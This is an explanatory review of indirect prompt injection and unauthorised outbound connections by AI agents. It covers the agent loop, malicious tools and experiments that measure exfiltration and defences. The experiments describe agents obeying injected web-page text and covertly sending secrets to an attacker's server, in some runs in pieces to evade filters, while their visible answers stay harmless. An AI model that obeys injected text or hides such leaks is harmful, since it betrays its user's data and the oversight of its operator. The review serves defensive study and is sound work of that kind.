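# Prompt injection, malicious tools and unauthorised outbound connections by AI agents

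## How text read by an agent can become a network connection

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on their results. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as fetching a web page, sending an email or running a command. Agents routinely work on material their users did not write, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Anyone who can add text to that material can include instructions, which the agent may follow as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An outbound connection, which papers also call egress, is a network request that leaves the agent's environment for another host. Injected instructions can cause the agent to connect to a host that nobody responsible for the agent chose. If the request carries data to a party outside the organisation without permission,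 it is called exfiltration. A malicious tool can cause the same kind of connection without any injected text.

### The agent loop

If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about composting, the model cannot open the page itself, because a language model only takes in and produces text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The agent does the work through an exchange between the model and the software around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

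The software first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains a system message, definitions of the available tools, standing instructions, some notes on the local environment and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to run it with. To summarise a web page, the model outputs a call to the page-fetching tool with the page's address. The connection to the website opens only when the software runs that tool. The software then appends the page's text to the prompt and queries the model again. This time the model produces a summary and no tool call, so the loop stops. Longer tasks repeat the loop many more times, and Bolin mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

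Codex resends the whole conversation history with every query. A page that the agent fetched at the second step is therefore still in the model's input at the fortieth, and in the user's next turn, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space. A tool call doesn't record why the model wrote it, so unless a permission check stops it, the software will run a call prompted by a stranger's web page just as it would run one prompted by the user's request.

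### Why the model cannot tell who wrote what

A model's context is all the text available to it at a given step, including instructions and tool results. The composting page and the user's request both appear there in the same form, as tokens (the numbers that stand for pieces of text). Suppose the page also contains a sentence addressed to AI agents, placed where human visitors will not notice it. The context now holds two instructions, and the model has little besides the text itself to work out which one to follow.

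Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field that should hold only data. They use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix may ever exist for language models, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, in which every token, whatever its source, passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

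Developers label the text that a model receives. Codex gives each item in its initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), and Anthropic's format puts a fetched page in a user message, inside a block marked as a tool result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

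Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role labels have little effect on how a model internally represents the role of a text. They wrapped identical web text in five different role labels and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Only the label varied, so the probes could learn nothing else. The researchers then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. In three models, text that sounded like a user but was labelled as a tool result, the case closest to a poisoned web page, still registered as user text with a probability of 79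 to 88%.

Attacks succeed more often when models show more of this confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is only a correlation, but in a separate test on chat requests, rewording the planted text to remove its style while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style is a cause. Plainly worded injections mostly failed in the same paper, succeeding 0 to 2% of the time on all models but one. The researchers suspect that models have memorised familiar attacks but still do not identify where text comes from. If so, they will not resist attacks with unfamiliar wording as well.

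The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first most people took it to mean a user attacking a chatbot directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker targets the user without accessing the system directly. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and classified the ways malicious text can reach a model, including through a web page retrieved by a search, an email, or a passage that a user unknowingly copies and pastes. They also recognised that a model with tools could use them to communicate back to the attacker.

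Many assistants fetch a preview of any link that appears in a conversation, even if the user doesn't ask for the page. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that the page's title and description then enter the context without the user seeing them. They use the term "context flattening" for the underlying practice of putting web text, user requests and system instructions into one undivided sequence, which largely removes the difference in privilege between them.

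### Three routes to a connection

The best record of a connection is on the machine and network of the program that opens it, and a block usually has to go there as well.

In the simplest case, the injected text leads the model to call a legitimate tool with a bad destination. The page-fetching tool in the composting example works as its maker intended, but the address is wrong. A request delivers the address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A model can write private data into an address, so a tool that its owner thinks of as read-only can also send data out. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, notes that data can also leak through tools that write to public code repositories, and that a tool call can leak a single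 bit to anyone able to observe whether it took place.

The program that runs a tool opens the network connection, and that program may not be on the customer's premises. Anthropic separates tools that the customer's own application runs, such as a shell or an in-house function, from tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and web fetch. When the customer's application runs the tool, the connection leaves through the customer's network, where a proxy or firewall can log and block it, and the application can record the tool call alongside it. A server-side fetch leaves from Anthropic's infrastructure. The customer's firewall records only ordinary traffic with Anthropic, so someone who searches only the firewall logs may wrongly conclude that no fetch took place. The evidence is in the response, which lists the server tools that ran and what they returned.

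A tool's own code can also make the connection, and then the model need not go wrong at all. Many tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". Imagine a third-party fetching tool that returns the composting page correctly and sends a copy of every request to its author. The model picked the right tool, gave it the right address and got the right page back. It receives a description of the tool and the tool's result, never the code, so training a model to resist injection does nothing here. (Tool poisoning, the hiding of instructions in a tool's description or other metadata, works on the model instead and belongs with the first route.)

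A log of tool calls will show nothing unusual in such a case. The extra connection appears in the telemetry of the machine that runs the MCP server, which records which process made which connection. If the tool's supplier hosts the server, the connection leaves from the supplier's network, and the customer cannot see or block it and can only stop sending data to the server. The agent's protections may not cover the server even when it runs on the user's own machine. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, a restricted environment that limits which files and hosts a program can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies; tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. The US National Security Agency (NSA) advises, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), routing outgoing connections from the MCP environment through a filtering proxy and logging every tool call with its exact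 parameters. Checking a tool only at installation is not enough. The NSA reports that an approved server can often change what it does or which data it reads without new approval, and Microsoft (2025), in a separate post for developers, lists exfiltration among the things a tool might start doing after such a change.

The remaining route needs no tool. The model writes a link or an image reference into its answer, and another program loads it. In Microsoft's account, the user's browser requests the image from the attacker's server to display it, and the image's address carries the data out. The attack is zero-click, meaning that the victim does nothing beyond using the product normally, in this case reading the reply. A plain link normally needs a click, but messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack preview links. The security company PromptArmor points out that a preview makes the same kind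 of network request as a click, as soon as the agent's reply arrives.

An agent with no network access can leak data this way. The connection comes from a browser or the messaging service, so the agent's tool log stays empty and a firewall around its sandbox makes no difference. The software that displays the answer should therefore block the connection. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind, Microsoft blocked the exfiltration technique without addressing whether the model could resist the injection. OpenAI checks the exact address against an independent index of the public web, reasoning that an address already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the address is not in the index, the user sees a warning or the agent tries another site.

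### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The first route exploits what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

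Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a capability the user had given it.

An agent reading a web page is in much the same position, with its user's access to mail, files and the network, while whoever wrote the page has none of these. According to Lan and colleagues, one difference is that Hardy's compiler mixed up whose authority it was using, whereas an agent cannot reliably tell what its user intended, since the request to fetch a page and an instruction inside that page both reach it as text. David C goes further and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair a classic confused deputy but can only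 reduce the risk from this one, so a designer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is severe, because an assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing that the stranger could not. In May 2026 the US cyber agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released advice on adopting agents that includes a confused deputy scenario, as TechInformed reported.

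The harm this confusion can cause depends on what the agent can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A summariser with no access to files or mail can leak little beyond the conversation itself. But users can easily combine all three capabilities by accident, because one tool can provide several of them. An email tool, for example, can give an agent access to private data and expose it to messages from strangers. GitHub's official MCP server had all three, since it could read public issues that anyone could file, access private repositories, and publish through pull requests. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of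 them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources themselves.

The trifecta is a good test for data theft by prompt injection, but it is poor at identifying other unwanted connections. A malicious tool can make such connections without any untrusted content in the agent's context, because its author's code is already running. An agent with no access to private data can still run an attacker's commands or send phishing links to its user's colleagues. Microsoft lists both as possible results of injection.

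### What makes a connection unauthorised

A connection is unauthorised if it goes to a destination or serves a purpose that neither the user nor the operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) approved, even if they permitted the tool that made it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires separate consent for using tools and sharing data. The application that hosts the agent must obtain the user's consent before it invokes any tool, and must not transmit the user's data elsewhere without consent. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce either requirement.

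The definition has to include purpose because of cases like the GitHub server, where the user chose the host but did not choose to publish private code. An allowlist, a list of the only hosts a system may contact, can specify approved destinations but not approved purposes. Approval can also be general. Someone who asks an agent to research composting has approved visits to gardening sites that nobody named in advance, so an unfamiliar host in the logs is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

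Clicked links are harder to classify because the user chose to open the page but hardly agreed to send the private data in its address. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that detects when information the assistant learned in the conversation would be sent to a third party. The product then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A user who confirms agrees to send that particular data, not just to browse. That consent still depends on the user reading the warning, and OpenAI observes that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking.

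## The Silent Egress experiment: 480 runs with network traffic as the measure

Many tests of prompt injection judge an attack by the model's final answer, so they can miss cases where an agent leaks data through a tool and still writes a normal answer. In the Silent Egress study of February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay measured network traffic instead. They set up a server to act as the attacker's collector and counted an attack as successful only if a request reached it. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a later study of the same danger, used imitation tools that record what an agent tries to send but never open a connection.

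### Set-up and measures

The eBay team ran the experiment locally with invented data. Their agent was a Python program built on qwen2.5:7b, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. The model was small enough to run on a good laptop and was more than a year old by then. The user sent the same message in every run, asking for a summary of a web page. The software automatically previewed the page and pasted its raw text into the context, up to 500 characters per field. The context also held a secret in plain view and a system prompt that explained only how to call tools.

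Lan and colleagues put the malicious instruction in one of four places on the page: the title, the body, the text of a link, or the meta description (a short summary that browsers don't display). The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instruction told it to send the secret either whole or in pieces across several requests. The researchers ran each of the 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

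Their main measure is the probability of egress:

$$P(\text{egress}) = \frac{\text{runs in which the collector received at least one request}}{\text{all runs}}$$

Any request counts, whatever it contains. A second measure, Leak@k, looks at the contents:

$$\text{Leak@}k = \frac{\text{runs in which any of the first } k \text{ requests contained sensitive data}}{\text{all runs}}$$

A run counts as positive if even a fragment of the secret leaks. Leak@1 therefore measures what leaks in the first request alone, which matters to anyone relying on a filter that inspects requests one at a time.

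The two measures can give different results. When the instruction was to send the secret whole, 238 of 240 runs produced a request to the collector, but only 232 had sensitive data in the first request. In the other six of the 238 runs, the agent contacted an unapproved host but apparently sent it no sensitive data, and a defender would still want to know about that contact.

### What reached the collector

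The collector received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. Redirects made almost no difference (213 of 240 runs, against 210 of 240 for direct delivery). The position of the text mattered a little, and the sending mode mattered more. The counts below are calculated from the rates Lan and colleagues give for each configuration and combine both delivery routes.

| Place of the instruction | Sent whole: runs reaching the collector | Sent in pieces: runs reaching the collector |
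|---|---|---|
| Title | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Body | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Link text | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta description | 58 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| All places | 238 of 240 | 185 of 240 |

An attacker who controls only a page's title and meta description, the fields that link previews use, would have done nearly as well against this agent as one who controls the whole page.

In 95% of the successful attacks, about 402 runs, the visible answer was harmless, and the user got the summary they had asked for. Lan and colleagues conclude that safety checks on a model's output would miss most such attacks. The experiment is convincing on this general point, because a check on the answer does not examine the outbound request. The exact figure is less certain. They do not explain how they judged an answer to be harmless, and they name no output filter that they ran on the answers, so 95%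 is not the miss rate of any real product. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a paper on covert prompt injection, also gives separate rates for attacks that leave no trace in the reply and attacks that the agent openly reports.

As a control, the team gave the agent harmless pages in 120 runs, and the collector received nothing. This shows that the injected text caused the requests. Lan and colleagues also call network egress an indicator with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but the control can't support that claim. There was no reason for a harmless page to include the collector's address, and the model was very unlikely to guess it. A defender in a real company doesn't know the attacker's address in advance and has to pick out one strange host among all the hosts that agents contact in ordinary work. The control doesn't measure the false alarm rate in that setting.

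### Sending the secret in pieces

Splitting the secret lowered P(egress) from 99% to 77%, with a drop for every position and both delivery routes. Lan and colleagues suggest that long instructions compete with the rest of the context for the model's attention, and that each extra tool call is another chance for the attack to fail. The second explanation seems more likely, because every field was cut to 500 characters, so the context can't have been very long.

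The Silent Egress paper also reports that splitting the secret across requests hides the leak. Leak@1 dropped from 0.967 to 0.263, and the abstract describes the method as a way past simple data loss prevention, the filters that companies use to spot sensitive data on its way out. This is plausible, since a filter that looks at one request at a time has less to recognise in a piece of a secret than in the whole. But the team only tested filters on secrets sent whole.

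The Leak@1 figure is also hard to interpret. Since a fragment counts as sensitive data, a split attack that works should make the run positive at the first request. Yet of the 185 split runs that reached the collector, only 63 were positive on Leak@1. Perhaps the other 122 began with a request that contained none of the secret, in which case many may have been failed attacks rather than stealthy ones. Or perhaps the scoring code counted only longer matches than the definition implies. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which every piece arrived, which would help decide between these explanations, but they give no value for it.

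For split sending, Silent Egress reports a Leak@3 of 0.158, lower than its Leak@1 of 0.263, which is impossible under the paper's own definition. If the first request contains sensitive data, then so does at least one of the first three, so Leak@k cannot fall as k grows. The gap amounts to about 25 runs, too many for rounding to explain. Either one of the numbers is an error or the team calculated them by different rules. Until this is resolved, the study supports only the weaker claim that splitting data makes single-request checks less useful and the attack less reliable. It gives no trustworthy figure for how much less useful the checks become.

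### Which defences stopped the requests

For the defence tests, the team ran one configuration (instruction in the body, direct delivery, secret sent whole) 30 times under each of nine conditions. A run counts as an attempt if the model tried to call the collector, whether or not the call got through.

| Condition | Runs with an attempt | Runs reaching the collector | P(egress) |
|---|---|---|---|
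| No defence | 30 | 30 | 1.000 |
| Hardened system prompt | 20 | 20 | 0.667 |
| Delimiters around web text | 30 | 30 | 1.000 |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 17 | 17 | 0.567 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious-address filter | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and to take instructions only from the user. It reduced successful attacks from 30 runs to 20, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such comparisons, but two attacks in three still worked. The delimiters, which marked the web text and included a note that everything inside was untrusted, had no effect on their own. Combining the two defences stopped three more attacks out of 30 than the hardened prompt alone, a difference that could easily be due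 to chance.

The allowlist row of the table shows that the model tried to contact the collector in all 30 runs, exactly as often as with no defence, but nothing got out. The software compared the host name in the model's tool call with a list of permitted hosts, found no match and refused to open the connection. That comparison is a few lines of ordinary code whose only inputs are the host name and the list, so text on a web page cannot change how it works. A system prompt only adds more text to the model's input, and the model may still follow the attacker's text instead. A limit on what the agent can do still applies when that happens.

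The zero was certain before the first run, provided the code had no bugs, because the allowlist had four hosts and the researchers deliberately gave the collector a domain that was not one of them. It therefore doesn't measure how well allowlists work in practice. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to send data through a site on the list. They don't report how the allowlist affected the agent's ability to do legitimate tasks. An agent that summarises whatever page its user names must be able to reach hosts that nobody listed beforehand, so applying a rule this strict to every fetch would stop it from doing its job.

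The team calls its filter for suspicious addresses "redirect detection" and recommends redirect-chain analysis based on its results, but the test used only direct delivery and so included no redirects. The filter refused addresses with certain features, such as particular domain endings or telltale words. The collector's address probably contained one of those words.

### The attempts that disappeared

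The two content filters inspect each finished request and block it if it seems to contain a secret. The keyword filter looks for words such as "password", and the entropy filter looks for long values with unusually unpredictable characters, such as random keys. The number of runs in which the model made an attempt fell from 30 to 7 under the keyword filter and to 0 under the entropy filter. These are the oddest results in the study, because a filter that acts on finished requests should not affect whether the model makes an attempt.

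Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids unpredictable values when such monitoring is active, but their description of the filter includes no way for the model to detect it in advance. The model might detect it after a refusal, but that would require at least one attempt, and they recorded none. A sample key printed elsewhere in the paper scores about 3.85 bits per character by the standard formula, just under the filter's threshold of 4. If the defence tests used a similar key, the filter should have let it through. Chance can't explain the absence of attempts either, because the same attack produced an attempt in every run with no defence. A change in the prompt, or in how the software logged attempts, could explain it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, so it gives no grounds for crediting the entropy filter with the result.

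The keyword filter triggered in only 7 runs, and in the other 23 the agent seems to have sent nothing, for unknown reasons. Silent Egress suggests that the model sometimes rewrote the secret in a form the filter missed, but a rewritten secret would then have reached the collector, and none did. The last row of the table, with every defence switched on, includes the entropy filter and therefore has that filter's problem too.

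### How far the 88% carries

The researchers describe their success rates as a lower bound, because they used simple, undisguised instructions and a real attacker would try harder. They also say the evaluation intentionally favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view and the system prompt contained no defences. Both descriptions are fair, so the 88% success rate, measured for one kind of attack on one weakly defended agent, could be higher or lower than the rate for deployed agents. Repeating each configuration 30 times helps account for randomness in the model's output but doesn't show how the agent would respond to instructions written differently.

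The choice of model matters most. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably, and a model that followed instructions perfectly would also carry out injected ones. However, they tested only one model. Training can also teach a model which instructions to ignore, and Ye and colleagues found that plainly worded injections almost always failed on all but one of the models they tried. Many agents share the design flaw that the eBay team exploited, which is that web text enters the same context as the user's request, but how often such an attack succeeds has to be measured for each model.

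### Tracking what influenced a tool call

Neither the model's judgement nor a fixed list of hosts fully solves the problem, so Lan and colleagues propose tracking provenance by recording which inputs influenced each tool call. They borrow the idea from dynamic taint analysis, in which a security tool marks untrusted input to a program and follows the mark as the program copies and combines data. In an agent, the software would mark a page's title, metadata and body as tainted on arrival, and any tool call influenced by that text would inherit the mark. When tainted data was about to reach somewhere sensitive, such as a file path or the parameters of a network request, the software could block the call, ask the user or log the call for later audit.

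Such a check doesn't depend on what the outgoing data looks like. Four characters of a key aren't recognisable as part of a secret, but the history of the call that sends them would still include a hostile page.

The team did not build this system, and their sketch does not address the hardest part, which is tracking data through a language model. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to another. A language model computes each piece of its output from everything in the context at once, so there is no copying step to follow. The sketch is also unclear about what the mark applies to. In a leak, the page supplies the destination and the idea of sending, but the secret comes from the user's side and isn't tainted. A working tracker needs one label for who may have influenced a call and another for who may see the data in it.

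*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) had already described a system with both labels, Microsoft's FIDES. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was, and only people who could read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual policy for outgoing data, which allows a call only if every recipient may read the data it contains.

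Under this scheme, the hostile page in the eBay experiment would make the context untrusted, and the secret would restrict the context's readers to the user. The code would refuse the call because the collector is not a permitted reader, whether the call contained the whole secret or a piece of it.

FIDES handles the missing copying step by assuming that everything in the context influenced the output. This is safe, but a single untrusted page taints the entire conversation, and from then on the policies forbid most of what the agent might usefully do. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables outside the main model's context, and the model can pass these to a tool by name without reading them. If the task depends on the content of the text, a second model with no tools reads it and can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, so an attacker can pass very little through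 the answer. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with injected attacks, FIDES stopped every injection when Costa and colleagues switched on suitable policies, but attacks got through with the policies off. The guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still be able to infer a little about the private data behind those choices. In May 2026 Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

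*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, counts FIDES among a growing group of defences that treat tool use as an information-flow problem. The group also includes NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), which tries to identify which inputs influenced an agent's actions. It audits logs after the agent has finished, so it can't stop a connection, but it could help an investigator explain one. It compares passages by meaning, because a model may paraphrase a source so heavily that none of the original wording remains. Sometimes a source leaves no text behind but steers the agent towards a different tool. For those cases, NeuroTaint removes or alters the suspect content and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. It also follows data that the agent saves in memory and retrieves days later.

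Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted content influenced a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block risky calls, not to explain them afterwards. Cai and colleagues also designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for. On two older benchmarks, which measure only whether the agent did something unsafe, the systems scored almost the same.

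### What tracking costs

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) published the most direct test of provenance checks on outgoing requests, *Flowsh*, in November 2026. They start from a weakness of fixed allowlists. Fetching a public page is normally harmless, but the address can contain confidential data, so always permitting the host is unsafe and always blocking it is too strict. Flowsh, a command shell through which agents run programs, instead decides on each request separately. It records every file that a command opens and every host that it contacts, and combines their labels with those of the agent's context. A proxy holds each outgoing request until the check is done, and even a plain page fetch counts as sending data. In the team's tests, a request could leave if nothing untrusted had influenced the command, or if the destination had permission to read the data.

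Kim and colleagues assumed that once hostile text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Their results therefore don't depend on how easily a particular model is manipulated, whereas the eBay figures do, which makes them hard to generalise. Some attacks tried to send private data out and others tried to overwrite protected files. With no restrictions, all 51 attack runs succeeded. With an allowlist and file rules based on settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 3 of 39 succeeded, all by overwriting a file. Flowsh stopped all 40 attack runs, with nobody available to approve exceptions.

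The restrictions left more work unfinished. On ordinary office tasks with no attack, the unrestricted agent completed 48 of 51 runs (94.1%), the agent with the allowlist completed 39, and the agent with Flowsh completed 30 (58.8%). All the runs that failed under Flowsh involved tasks that needed both confidential data and untrusted content. The agent completed 6 of 27 such runs and all 24 of the others. This is Willison's lethal trifecta again, because many useful jobs, like comparing a private project with papers found on the web, need the same combination that makes theft possible.

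Flowsh can complete most of that work if someone can approve exceptions. With a hypothetical approver who always decided correctly, it completed 45 of 51 runs and asked for approval about 1.2 times per completed task. The unrestricted set-up would have needed to ask 6.7 times to cover every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Real approvers are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users accept roughly 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code and pay less attention as the prompts pile up. Flowsh can tell the user which confidential data is about to go where, but its designers have not yet tested whether this helps people make better decisions.

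## Tests across several models: how often injected instructions are obeyed

The eBay experiment tested only one small model, so it can't show how well a better model resists on its own. In August 2026 Md Habibur Rahman and Jaeho Kim published *The Framing Gap*, which compares six models from five families. Their agent held a decoy secret and was told to send it only to one trusted host. It read a web page it had been asked to summarise, then took one step, either sending data with a simulated tool or finishing. Rahman and Kim paired every poisoned page with a clean one. They counted an attack as successful if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page but, after reading the poisoned one, included it in its reply or in a call to an untrusted host.

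Ten kinds of openly worded attack failed against gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in all 200 trials. The other five models leaked the secret in 10% to 26% of trials. The researchers then tried eight pages designed to cause the same leak, seven of them less openly worded.

| Model | Leaks, openly worded attacks | Leaks, set of eight pages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
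| qwen2.5:7b | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| llama3.1:8b | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| gemma2:9b | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| mistral:7b | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The average for gpt-4o combines pages with very different results. Two of the eight worked in all 20 trials and three never worked. One of the two that always worked on gpt-4o never worked on gpt-4o-mini. When Rahman and Kim slightly reworded each of those two pages in five ways, success on gpt-4o ranged from 0 to 100% for one page and from 0 to 70% for the other. They warn that their averages describe the wordings they happened to choose. Their study does show that a model can refuse every openly worded attack and still obey some rewordings every time. Such rewordings were not always easy to find, since 13 attacks they wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials.

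The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 trials, although gpt-4o had obeyed some of the same pages every time when Rahman and Kim called it directly. ChatGPT adds its own instructions and perhaps filters, and may run a different model, so they don't say which made the difference. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%.

### Defences that failed and defences that held

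The researchers tested several defences on Llama-3.1-8B in a separate set-up, where attacks from the eight pages succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence. The success rate was 38.8% with channel separation, which gives the model the web page in a separate input from the instructions. It was 32.5% with SecAlign, a version of the model with extra training to ignore instructions in that input. SecAlign was working as designed, since it resisted a textbook injection in all 20 trials while the ordinary model obeyed in all 20, but its training didn't carry over to the reworded attacks on an agent with tools.

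Rahman and Kim treat the differences between these three rates as noise because they put the gap between two identical gpt-4o runs at "≈13" points. Those runs leaked in 51 and 64 of 160 trials, a gap of 13 trials but only 8 percentage points. Channel separation did 17.6 points worse than no defence, so it may have made this model easier to fool, though one run per condition is too little to be sure.

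Two defences brought the rate to zero. One was an allowlist, which does this by design, as in the eBay test. The other splits the agent into a planner, which chooses the tool calls without access to the page, and a reader, which summarises the page without access to the secret. With this split, nine of ten summaries of clean pages were still good. Summarising is a favourable case for this defence, because an agent can plan a summary without knowing what the page contains.

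Rules written into the prompt were less dependable. With gpt-4o, a rule against disclosing the secret did very little. The agent leaked it in 31.9% of trials with the rule and 38.1% without it. A much broader rule stopped all 120 attempts, but when the researchers removed its catch-all phrase and left only a list of forbidden acts, 39 of 80 attempts succeeded. A separate model whose only job was to look for hidden instructions flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. The researchers call this result an upper bound because the model's prompt named the behaviour it was looking for.

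### Why wording matters so much

Rahman and Kim argue that gpt-4o took the injected instruction for part of its task and carried it out, rather than being persuaded to drop a refusal. They base this on the weak effect of the confidentiality rule. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking from style, even when the role markers contradict it, which might explain the mistake.

They also tested the idea on agents that had a shell and a local file of secrets. Each agent had to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload the file. Plain instructions mostly failed, but when the page also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. In a related test on chat requests, absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument seems to have made almost no difference.

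Rahman and Kim did not look at the models' internal activity, so neither paper proves the other's explanation. But both results fit Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models have only memorised familiar attacks.

### Training on more attacks

Developers try to make more attacks familiar to the model through red-teaming, which means attacking their own system. An automated attacker searches for injections that work, and the developers train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a larger collection of working attacks apparently did not improve the training.

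Researchers ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They then tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that were not in either copy's training data. Under the most effective kind, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the injected task in 19 of the 40 cases (47.5%), and the other copy did so in 11 (27.5%).

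Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that agents trained on the bigger collection "came out easier to hijack" than agents trained on the smaller one. Zorz notes that the team picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so both versions were probably still harder to hijack than with no training.

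The evidence from this comparison is weak. The researchers compared the two collections four times, using two models and two training methods, and the larger collection gave the worse result three times. One gap was 19 to 11, but the others were only one or two tasks out of 40. Even the gap of 19 to 11 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten if the two collections were equally good.

He, Wang and colleagues suspect a generator that finds one working trick keeps rewording it, so the larger collection held more copies but few new techniques. To check this, they used a language model to identify each injection's technique, then measured how well the techniques collected so far accounted for a set of unseen attacks. For both generators, the score stopped rising early. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the generator for successful attacks that the known techniques don't explain. Depending on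 the model, agents trained with it obeyed injected instructions in 0 to 10% of the 40 tasks when attackers could revise each injection about 250 times.

Training can also lower the attack rate by making an agent do less. Llama-3.1-8B finished 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training. After training to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour, it had its lowest attack rates, 15% and 20%, but finished only about 16% of ordinary tasks. PIPETTE avoided this with Qwen3-4B, which finished 65% of tasks, up from 62% before training.

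### Testing what caused a tool call

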